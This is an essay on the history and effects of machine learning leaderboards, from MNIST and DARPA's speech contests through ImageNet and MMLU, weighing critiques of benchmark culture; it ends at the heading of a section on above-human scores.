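# Leaderboards in machine learning and the neglect of trustworthiness and alignment

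## What a leaderboard is and how it became the test of progress

In machine learning, a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on a shared test or by the votes of people who have tried them. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out the rules for a task from examples, instead of programmers writing them. Researchers call the result a model. For about four decades, the field has judged its progress mostly by such rankings. Researchers show that a new method beats the best published score, and companies include a table of scores when they announce a new AI system.

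A benchmark is a task, a dataset and a metric that a research community shares to compare systems. The best published score on a benchmark is called the "state of the art", or SOTA.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a benchmark as having four parts. The learning problem defines what the model has to predict. The benchmark's makers split the dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they use only for scoring. The metric turns the model's outputs into a number, and a public leaderboard ranks models by that number.

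Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers assembled in the 1990s from data of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The problem is to say which digit, 0 to 9, a small image shows. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. For several years Yann LeCun, one of its makers, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Datasets* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, reprint it as it stood on 2 February 1999. It had 28 entries, among them these:

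| Method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0 |
| K-nearest-neighbours | 5.0 |
| K-nearest-neighbours, slanted digits straightened | 2.4 |
| Virtual support vector machine | 0.8 |
| LeNet-5 (neural network), with distorted training images | 0.8 |
| Boosted LeNet-4 (neural network) | 0.7 |

Take the K-nearest-neighbours row. Training hardly deserves the name here: the program stores the 60,000 training images together with their correct labels. The researcher then feeds it the 10,000 test images without labels. For each one, the program finds the few stored images whose pixels differ least from it and outputs the digit that most of them carry. Finally the researcher compares the answers with the true labels and computes

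error(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, xᵢ a test image, yᵢ its true label, n the number of test images, and ℓ a rule that gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. With 500 misread digits out of 10,000 the error is 5.0%, which earns 25th place out of 28. Straightening the slanted digits before the comparison brings the error down to 2.4%, and the method climbs to 14th.

The example also shows why the test images have to stay out of training. A program that looks up the single nearest stored image will find every training image in its store and get them all right, without being able to read anything new.

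Researchers want the score to tell them the error rate that the model would show on an endless supply of fresh digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that together justify that step: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. Benchmarks don't meet these conditions automatically. In the original NIST data, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students, so a score would have measured how well a program trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students'. MNIST mixes digits from both groups in its training and test sets. With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 1%, chance typically moves a score by about a tenth of a percentage point in either direction, which is as large as the gaps between several neighbouring entries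 near the top of the 1999 table.

The table had two columns, method and test error. Someone choosing a digit reader for a bank might also want to know whether it misreads some customers' handwriting more often than others', or whether it can flag a digit it cannot read. Trustworthiness usually refers to the qualities beyond average task score that decide whether people can rely on a system. The ones that matter most here are fairness (whether it serves different groups of people comparably well), interpretability (whether people can find out why it gave an answer) and reliability (whether it keeps working when conditions change). Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise for it, which is a problem for machine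 learning because the field relies on optimising measures.

### Early tests without a common yardstick

In the mid-1950s, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen tried to get a computer at Lincoln Laboratory to tell printed As from printed Os. Other laboratories used different letters, scanners and methods. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) describes the result as a crisis in which, by the 1960s, pattern recognition researchers could not compare one another's systems. Before the 1980s, according to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023), they rarely defended a learning program by its percentage of correct labels, because such percentages meant little when everyone used different data. Some praised their programs for originality instead.

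Bill Highleyman came closest to a benchmark in the modern sense. His 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters outlined many of the principles of later benchmarks, and he mailed his data to other researchers. General statistical methods had error rates of 42 to 60% on it. In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, Munson, Duda and Hart (1968) reduced the error rate to 32% by detecting edges before classifying the characters. They also estimated the lowest error rate that people could achieve on the same characters and suggested it as the standard to aim for, which would now be called a human baseline.

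Highleyman had set the task himself, and his employer, Bell Labs, gained little from it. According to a thread by the machine learning researcher Ben Recht, which the writer gwern copied to a forum, Highleyman and Bell Labs both concluded that the computers of 1959 were not capable of the task, and Highleyman left the subject for good.

### The funders lose patience

Shared tests then mostly went out of use until the 1980s. For much of that time, the funders of AI research in the United States, mainly the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA), did not ask for them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes this period using interviews and archives. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's early computing programmes, believed in funding people rather than projects. MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, and for the next three decades grants of two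 to three million dollars a year went to a few leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions.

According to an account that DARPA commissioned, some of its programme managers in the 1980s lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work they funded. Grantees also had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another at meetings. So a manager would watch whether the speaker was nervous or sweating and whether the audience was bored.

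The researchers had no better way to measure progress. They demonstrated their ideas on toy problems such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, chess with a restricted set of moves, or a virtual world of blocks, and methods that succeeded on these rarely worked on larger problems. Around 1980 companies began to invest heavily in expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from facts and if-then rules that specialists enter by hand. These programs failed on cases nobody had anticipated. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule linking those diseases to the patient's sex. By the late 1980s start-ups were closing and the unconditional grants had stopped, a collapse that people in the field call an "AI winter".

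Speech recognition had gone through its own funding slump earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol, and few people wanted to pay for it for most of the next fifteen years.

### DARPA's speech contests

That history explains why the new system started with speech. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget and a field with a bad reputation, proposed a competition. DARPA would set a task, entrants would run their programs on recordings they had not heard before, and DARPA would give the grant to the makers of the program that transcribed the most words correctly. This arrangement was formally called the Common Task Framework, though participants also disparagingly called the contests "bake-offs".

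Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. The program estimates those probabilities from recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. BBN's system won by a small margin, which surprised most people. The following year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model won easily.

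Wayne had NIST produce and maintain the shared data. One early dataset was TIMIT, about five hours of speech in which 630 people, mostly employees of Texas Instruments, read ten sentences each. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. TIMIT was already divided into fixed training and test sets.

In return for funding, the contractors had to accept DARPA's conditions. DARPA chose the problem, divided it into tasks small enough to measure, and let company laboratories compete against universities. Winners and losers both had to disclose their methods, so that everyone could learn from each round. They also had to take the test twice a year, which one speech researcher complained was "like being in first grade again". But Kenneth Church, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. They had found that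 a quick score let them try a change, keep it if the score went up, and start again.

DARPA could now see whether it was getting anything for its money, which it had been unable to do for thirty years. Church adds that the results made good plots, which help a programme manager argue for the next budget.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) suggests that the 1987 contest helped bring on the AI winter by showing that the best AI of the day could not beat crude statistics. Koch and Peterson instead describe the contest as a response to a collapse in confidence that had already begun. Barocas and colleagues likewise describe the mid-1980s as a funding winter that Wayne was trying to get out of. The view that the winter came first is better supported, since a shortage of money made Sears's proposal attractive and made researchers put up with it.

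### Why a number could end an argument

AI researchers had published in journals and reviewed one another's work for decades before 1987, but this had not settled much. Koch and Peterson explain why by distinguishing two ways scientists in a field can decide what counts as progress.

They call the first kind organic evaluation. It happens through peer review, citation and colleagues gradually taking up an idea or ignoring it, with nobody in charge. The people involved weigh many qualities against each other, such as novelty, robustness, simplicity, cost and how much a theory explains, and this can take years. In formal evaluation, a central organiser picks one or a few qualities, standardises the measurement and gets an answer straight away. Most sciences use both. Biologists may argue for a decade about what a bacterium is doing, but when someone wants to give patients a treatment, everyone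 expects a trial with a clear result.

Organic evaluation works only if evaluators roughly agree on what makes a good contribution, and in early AI they did not. Some wanted programs that resembled the brain, others wanted programs that resembled human reasoning, and others wanted programs built on formal logic. Appeals to realism could not settle the disagreement, because the brain and mind were too poorly understood to check a program against. Reviewers from one school therefore had no reason to accept the standards of another. John McCarthy, who lamented the field's "separate empires", and Marvin Minsky started out as close colleagues at MIT but ended up with rival schools.

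The speech contest made that agreement unnecessary. The two teams could believe what they liked about language as long as both accepted beforehand that they would be scored on how many words they transcribed correctly from recordings neither had seen. Linguists who favored theory had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", but that view became hard to defend after they lost to one twice.

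But the contest showed only which system got more words right, not whether a rule-based theory of language was true. Everyone knew that counting words was crude, since it ignored how much a word mattered to the sentence. The result also depended on timing. Hidden Markov models had been around since the 1960s, but the computers and digital recordings needed to train them became available only later, by 1987. Rule-based systems might well have won the same contest in 1970. Koch and Peterson's 45 interviews include the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the contests, and who have every reason to remember them as a success. But the scores and the fact that other fields soon copied the format don't depend on anyone's memory.

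Ben Recht goes further in argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, the write-up of a talk. He argues, without meaning it as praise, that machine learning has no foundation apart from evaluation. Researchers cannot prove that a model will work on new examples, so they persuade one another by demonstration, which anyone can repeat with shared data and code.

### From the repository to the prize

Some shared tests began without a sponsor. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), started putting datasets on a server for anybody to download. The UCI repository grew to more than 500 datasets, most of them small. The most popular contains measurements of 150 iris flowers, and the task is to name each flower's species. Researchers reported their accuracy next to earlier results on the same data, with no prize or official ranking. Using well-known data made their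 results more credible, because they could not have invented the data to suit their methods.

Conferences began to hold their own contests without DARPA in the 1990s and 2000s, and then increasingly with company money. Koch and Peterson write that a state-of-the-art result eventually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to get into the leading venues, though such a result was not always enough.

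The Netflix Prize was the most famous of the company contests. From October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how its subscribers would rate films. It released about 100 million ratings, by some 480,000 subscribers on 17,770 films, and withheld about three million more. Netflix scored entries by the gap between their predictions and the withheld ratings. It used half of these ratings for a running public leaderboard and saved the other half to pick the winner, so that a team could not win merely by adjusting its entry to the leaderboard. By September 2009, 5,169 teams had made 44,014 submissions.

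Netflix got three years of work from thousands of people for one prize. The contest's ranking also convinced researchers that matrix factorisation beat the usual approach of looking for similar users. This technique gives every subscriber and every film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations as early as 1998. The contest also harmed subscribers' privacy, which its metric did not measure. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched the supposedly anonymous ratings with public reviews on the film site IMDB and identified some of the subscribers. Class actions and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission followed, and Netflix cancelled the sequel it had announced.

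Competitions of this kind continued after the scandal. Kaggle, a start-up founded in April 2010, organised hundreds of them for paying companies and other organisations, and Google bought it in 2017. The sponsor provides a problem and a dataset, Kaggle keeps part of the data secret, and the sponsor receives a ranked list of solutions.

### ImageNet and the turn to deep learning

ImageNet began as an academic database of pictures from the web, which Jia Deng and colleagues published in 2009. They sorted the pictures by the nouns of an English dictionary database, and about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the labels. The contest that made it famous, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran every year from 2010 to 2017 on a subset with 1,000 categories. Its best-known task was to name what a photograph shows, and the score was the share of photographs that a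 model got wrong. The choice of categories was odd, with three kinds of people (groom, baseball player, scuba diver) and 118 breeds of dog. The many breeds had a purpose, since researchers at the time wanted models to get better at telling very similar classes apart.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them; "deep learning" refers to networks with many layers. AlexNet's design closely followed a network that LeCun had built in 1989, but AlexNet was much larger. LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Its makers could train a network of that size because they used graphics chips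 and because ImageNet had 1.3 million labelled pictures.

Koch and Peterson counted publications in a sample of 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues and found that work on neural networks surged from 2013 while work on the other main methods stagnated, which began what they call a monoculture. ImageNet's creators had no product to sell. Companies that already had large amounts of data and computing power gained the most, and they hired leading neural network researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-created AlexNet, went to Google, and LeCun went to Facebook in 2013.

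The earlier MNIST results complicate this story. In 1999 a support vector machine, a rival method with a firmer mathematical basis, matched LeNet-5 at 0.8%. Barocas and colleagues count such results among the reasons interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Researchers therefore used the same kind of table to drop neural networks and, a decade or so later, to take them up again. Both tables were accurate, but the MNIST table could not show what would happen at a thousand times the scale, and nobody reading it in 1999 had a way of knowing.

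### GLUE, MMLU and the product launch

After image recognition, language research got its own benchmark in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which averages the results of several language tasks into one score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, observe that researchers came to treat GLUE and ImageNet as defining the essential tasks for any model, and drew conclusions from them well beyond what their makers had set out to test. They don't dispute that such benchmarks are useful, but they object to calling them "general".

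MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) followed, with 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. MNIST and ImageNet had given everyone the same training set, so a better score pointed to a better method. By the time of MMLU, the benchmark no longer included a shared training set, only a test set. Developers of large language models each train on whatever text they can gather from the internet, so a higher MMLU score may mean a better method, more data, or closer preparation for that kind of question.

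The audience for benchmark scores has also changed. DARPA used scores to decide whom to fund, but companies now publish scores they select themselves to persuade others to pay them. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that technology executives now recite their MMLU figures to shareholders, and that news of an upset on reasoning benchmarks had recently shaken stock markets.

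Some current measures of progress come from outside the AI companies. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, rates models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls METR's chart of these ratings the most famous in AI. In April 2026 the chart put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, double the figure for the previous leader two months before. The uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and a test can measure a model accurately only if it includes tasks the model fails. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MNIST took many years to saturate, but Quanta Magazine describes new benchmarks for language models as being made and solved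 "with clockwork regularity".

### "The mistake that made machine learning"

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He means that researchers misused them, not that they were a bad idea. The textbook rule in statistics is to lock the test set away and score only the finished model on it, once. The guarantee that a test score predicts performance on fresh data depends on following this rule. Machine learning researchers instead put the test sets on the internet, scored their models repeatedly, and used each score to guide the next attempt. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers, each with many unreported runs behind it. In theory, this much reuse should have reduced the rankings to noise.

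Model rankings largely carry over between image benchmarks. Models that rank high on CIFAR-10 also tend to rank high on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order largely holds on other datasets. To test this further, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy percentages, however, do not carry over, even between quite similar datasets. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's lasting product is the ranking, and that "95% accurate" means little outside the test that produced it.

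In the same essay, Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' points: that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming as Goodhart's law predicts, pass on social biases and favour big companies. He argues that the field advanced anyway, driven mainly by competition on leaderboards. This defence is weaker than it sounds, as he more or less admits when he calls the success an observation made in hindsight. Computing power and datasets also grew enormously over the same years, and there is no comparable field that developed without leaderboards. The ImageNot result is stronger evidence, because the experiment could have come out the other way. But its models all trained on the same images for a single task, and Hardt warns that rankings of language models, which have unknown training data and are averaged over many tasks, have not shown the same stability.

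## How rankings steer what researchers work on

DARPA officials used scores from their speech contests to decide who got grants. Since then, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, benchmarks have become the main way machine learning researchers coordinate their work around shared problems. No single official runs this system. Students picking datasets, reviewers judging papers, laboratories hiring and companies buying may consult a ranking or worry about how others will interpret one.

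### What reviewers ask for

Before a conference accepts a paper, a few other researchers review it and recommend whether to accept it. If reviewers want a paper to beat the best published score, researchers have a reason to choose projects where they can beat it.

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for large language models. Three worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and all three said that reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models, which one called "a tradition". The two who studied how people use computers had not met this expectation, and one of them explained that their field accepts papers whose models are no longer the newest. The two who worked on computer systems and privacy had not met it either. Reviewers in those fields judge a contribution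 by its theoretical guarantees, such as a proven limit on how much private information can leak.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that how much leaderboards matter to researchers depends more on the customs of their field than on their personal attitudes. That may well be right, but the study included only eight people, with one to three per field. They were five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one department at the University of Waterloo in Canada and through acquaintances. One person conducted and coded all the interviews. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample can't support general claims. A count such as "three out of three" is too small to quote as a rate.

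One participant complained that reviewers in their field sometimes asked why a paper had not used a larger model, when no university group could have paid for the computing. "I don't think it's fair", the participant said, comparing their own resources with those of a researcher at Google.

There is far more evidence about what authors write to get past reviewers. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. A team of six read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper line by line, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality presented as desirable. They had also listed ethical principles and user rights beforehand, so that they would not overlook any that came up.

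| Quality presented as desirable | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96 |
| Generalisation (working on new data) | 89 |
| Building on past work | 88 |
| Quantitative evidence | 85 |
| Efficiency | 84 |
| Novelty | 77 |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0 |

Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any need in society that their work might serve, and only four made a rigorous attempt to connect their work to such a need. Two papers mentioned possible harms, and only one of them discussed those harms.

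Two members of the team independently read 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of the individual decisions but only moderately on which values a whole paper contained (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That much disagreement could change the order in the middle of the table, but the entries at zero would very likely still be rare.

The cause of the pattern is harder to establish. Birhane and colleagues did not measure exposure to leaderboards, and they had no comparison group from another field. Highly cited papers on battery chemistry might also emphasize performance without mentioning justice. Authors also promoted more than accuracy, with 84% recommending their methods as efficient, for example because they needed less data or training time. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, and NeurIPS has since introduced an ethics checklist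 for authors. The figures show what successful authors thought would impress their peers, which is consistent with rankings shaping research, but the study did not test whether they do.

Reviewers sometimes accept a paper without a winning score. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. They explicitly did not claim that their images were better than those of existing methods. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that benchmarks have too much power over AI research, report that one reviewer thought the submission might not be strong enough for the conference. They take this as evidence that reviewers focused on benchmarks are poor at recognising new ideas. But the conference accepted the paper, and it became one of the most cited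 in machine learning. Papers that reviewers rejected and everyone forgot would support the argument in *Position* better, but they are hard to collect.

### Datasets that come with a score to beat

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new method for recognising plant diseases from photographs. She could collect her own pictures to suit the problem. But if her method gets 80% of them right, readers can't tell whether that is good, because no one else has tested a method on those pictures. If she uses a well-known dataset, she can compare her score with twenty others.

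In the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch adds that authors may have to use a widely recognised dataset to give a paper legitimacy, even when they know of one that fits the task better. Each author who does so adds another result to the recognised dataset, which makes it a little harder for the next author to avoid.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far this has gone. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue of papers and datasets that volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers maintained, and downloaded it in June 2021. For their main analysis they sorted 26,691 papers into 133 tasks, such as facial recognition or judging whether a text is positive or negative. Then they calculated for each task how unevenly researchers spread their work over the available datasets, using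 the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n · Σⱼ xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers on the task used dataset i, and n is the number of datasets. The result is then multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small n. A value of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one.

If researchers have used a task's five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times, the differences between all pairs, with each pair counted in both directions, add up to 480. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 100 gives 0.48, and multiplying by the correction of 5/4 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues found the same median for 2020, so in a typical task a few datasets got most of the use. Their statistical model estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for each task's size, its age and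 other lasting differences between tasks.

NLP was the exception, with concentration growing more slowly than elsewhere. Whether it grew at all depended on how Koch and colleagues set up their statistical model. NLP researchers also built more datasets of their own and borrowed fewer. This seems to conflict with the Waterloo interviews, in which only the NLP researchers felt pressure to match the state of the art. Perhaps their reviewers insist on a comparison with the best model but care little about which dataset it uses. Or the three people interviewed in 2026 may not be representative of the researchers who wrote the thousands of papers from before 2021.

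Across the field, researchers took their dataset from another task 53% of the time on average, according to *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023), a summary of the study with nearly the same title. Most research communities had created more datasets for their own task than they had imported, but researchers passed over the ones made for their task. ImageNet, for example, began as a test of recognising objects, and researchers now also use it to test programs that generate images. A dataset that represents object recognition well may be a poor representation of image generation.

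The popular datasets also come from few institutions. Twelve out of some 400 had created the datasets behind more than half of all use. In facial recognition, eight datasets accounted for 72.3% of use, and four of those had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government. The makers of MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, two of the most widely used datasets in the field, withdrew them because they contained the faces of people who had never consented. Few researchers heard about the withdrawals, and some kept using the data long afterwards.

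Koch says concentration could create a false impression of progress or lead to poor results for groups of people missing from the data, but calls these dangers possible implications and "not empirical findings". The study shows that researchers crowded onto fewer datasets, but not that rankings caused this. Some crowding would happen without leaderboards, because good datasets can cost millions of dollars and very few organisations have data such as the logs of self-driving cars. Some of it is also healthy, because researchers can't compare scores on a dataset that nobody else has used. The figures stop at 2020, before large language models changed what researchers test and how.

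### Money, jobs and purchases

Companies now spend much more on AI research than the government does, and their reasons for caring about scores are less formal than DARPA's were. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Researchers at Apple, Google and Microsoft told Koch and Peterson that large companies prefer adding data and computing power to looking for new ideas. A principal scientist at Apple explained that the gain in benchmark scores might shrink over time but was guaranteed, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

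In Birhane and colleagues' sample of the most influential papers, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Counting funding as well, 79% of the later papers had a tie to a company and 81% had a tie to a university. Lotfi and colleagues cite research by Klinger and others, who found that AI work with private-sector involvement covers a narrower range of topics than academic work and has more influence. Lotfi and colleagues partly blame benchmark culture, because if a small gain on a shared test counts as progress, a laboratory can make progress largely by spending more on computing power. That argument is reasonable, but companies had many other reasons to hire these researchers, and none of these figures is evidence that a high place on a leaderboard helps anyone get a job.

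Buyers used benchmarks long before machine learning researchers did. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes how computer customers in the 1960s wanted standard problems for comparing a growing number of expensive machines. The Auerbach Corporation, a consultancy, prepared detailed reports for them. The measure was often how long a machine took to do a job like one the customer had, so it was close to what the customer was paying for. A buyer of a language model today gets percentages on exam questions. One of the Waterloo interviewees said, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%".

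Seven of those eight interviewees chose their models mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and one estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of such choices. They tried models on their own tasks and kept whatever was good enough. Several waited weeks or months before trying a model that had just reached the top of a leaderboard. One NLP researcher had grown tired of company launches that amaze everybody at first and then disappoint them.

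Sadeghi and colleagues emphasise what they call a paradox, that all eight participants distrusted the rankings but kept using them. Their own tally doesn't quite support this. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one said of model rankings, "I've never checked it". Only three described using a leaderboard to narrow down their options. The interviewer also showed everyone examples of leaderboards to start the conversation, so some of the distrust may have formed during the interview. The behaviour of the participants who did use rankings isn't very paradoxical either, because even an unreliable list can help to narrow down hundreds of models, and one participant described it this way.

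When asked what leaderboards leave out, seven of the eight participants named cost, and five wanted separate scores for separate tasks, such as mathematics or coding. Participants also asked for margins of error and for the rate at which a model fails or makes things up. The systems and privacy researchers wanted tests of how well a model withstands deliberate attacks. Some of these requests concern trustworthiness, but cost came up most often.

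### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson make the most ambitious claim about the effect of rankings. They call present-day AI research a monoculture of deep learning with ever larger networks, and argue that benchmarking created the conditions for it. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop gives large harvests at the expense of variety.

Their argument starts with the 1990s and 2000s, when computers were slow and datasets small. Several families of methods had similar accuracy, so researchers were free to care about other qualities. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions, so people could follow how it reached a result. Support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees. Authors often printed a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which made methods that learned from little data look good. Later authors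 mostly replaced these graphs with a table of accuracy scores.

Then graphics chips and large datasets arrived, and neural networks benefited from them far more than the other methods did. Tables that listed only accuracy showed this gain, but not that the networks needed huge amounts of data and electricity, or that hardly anyone could say how they reached their answers. For a researcher who needed a state-of-the-art result to publish, the safest plan was to improve the current winner slightly.

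In a later version of their paper, retitled *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson added that there was a "symbiosis" between benchmarking and deep learning. Researchers rewarded accuracy, and large networks were uniquely good at it. But the networks were so opaque that colleagues found it harder to judge them by theory or careful reading, so they relied on the scores even more.

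In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a prize at NeurIPS for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In their speech, they recalled how the conference's "rigor police" used to keep authors honest about their mathematics, and they compared current work on deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied angrily that giving up methods that work because nobody has a theory of them yet is like looking for lost car keys under the street light when you dropped them somewhere else. Both sides accepted that the networks worked and that nobody could fully explain why. They disagreed about how much an explanation mattered, which benchmark scores could not settle.

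Koch and Peterson write that the rival methods "effectively faded away" after 2013, but their publication counts show only that the methods' share of research shrank. The amount of research on them held level while the field as a whole grew very fast. A student who wanted to work on Bayesian methods in 2018 had about as much new literature to read as one in 2012. But if attention followed the shares, she had a much smaller chance of finding a job advertisement or a reviewer who cared.

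Leaderboards may have caused this, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. Graphics chips, large datasets and company money all arrived within a few years of each other, and Koch and Peterson give each of them a role. Another possible explanation is that deep learning was better at most of the things people wanted, which researchers would have noticed without a public ranking, although probably later. As with Hardt's defence of benchmarks, there is no comparable field without leaderboards to check the claim against. The counts of datasets and of stated values don't establish a cause either, since they show only changes that accompanied the rise of rankings. The only people in these studies who report a cause directly are the three NLP researchers at Waterloo, who say that they compare their work with the top models because reviewers expect it.

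### Ideas that need time

Lotfi and colleagues worry more about what happens to losing methods than about which method wins. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. They argue that ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look useless.

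Machine translation is their best example. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, yet statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s. Anyone with a new idea also had to match systems that others had spent years tuning and collecting data for. The benchmarks may have delayed neural translation, but they did not suppress it for good, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it finally won on those benchmarks. Researchers working on translation then developed the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh how much each word matters to every other word. Nobody could have foreseen that other researchers would use it to build today's language models and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

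People remember examples like this partly because they turned out well. For every idea that deserved a second chance, there may be fifty that didn't, and a field that kept funding them all would have little money left for anything else. Lotfi and colleagues don't estimate how many good ideas the present system loses.

Campolo offers a reason why slow work fares badly. In the eighteenth century people wrote of "the present state of the art", and he thinks the word "present" still belongs there. A state-of-the-art result doesn't measure how far away any final goal is. Once a benchmark is saturated, researchers build a harder one with more "headroom" and start another series of small improvements. Everyone can expect next year to look much like this year, with better numbers. A project that will have no results to show for eight years doesn't fit into such a series.

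Campolo also suggests that researchers accept this willingly. He quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who compared the cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and called it addictive. Campolo presents these ideas as hypotheses, without data, but they add a point that is missing from the talk of pressure from reviewers, which is that many researchers like working this way.

### What shared tasks make possible

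Researchers have good reasons to like leaderboards. The statistician David Donoho argues that with shared data, shared code and open competition, a researcher can take a stranger's method, run it the same afternoon, change one part and see whether the result improves, without asking anyone's permission. Lotfi and colleagues accept his case as "real and valuable". Koch points out that only five graduate students may be able to go through a given paper's code and judge the contribution in detail, but everyone else can understand the score. A small group also doesn't have to pay for the data, since the institution that built the dataset has already done so.

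Rankings help newcomers because a researcher with a good score can get noticed without already being known. Contests also expose weak ideas quickly, as DARPA's did with rule-based speech recognition. But quick judgments can be wrong, as they were when it became fashionable to abandon neural networks in the late 1990s.

Donoho goes further and claims that the successes of machine learning lie essentially in the fields that have applied shared tasks systematically. This is also an association, and critics can explain it differently. A contest needs something to count, such as correctly transcribed words, and problems of that kind may be easier to make progress on. Recht describes machine learning as a huge search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals approachable by small, measurable steps, and ignores the rest. He and Donoho agree about how the system works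 but disagree about how important the problems that nobody can score are.

The benefit to newcomers has probably shrunk as the price of competing has risen. In 1999 anyone with a decent computer could try to beat the results in the table for handwritten digits, but the Waterloo participant whose reviewers wanted a larger model could not afford to compete. Another NLP researcher in the same study got around this by avoiding benchmarks on which the leading models already did well. The researcher looked instead for small areas where those models still did badly, expecting to find something new there.

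## Scores above the human level and what they show

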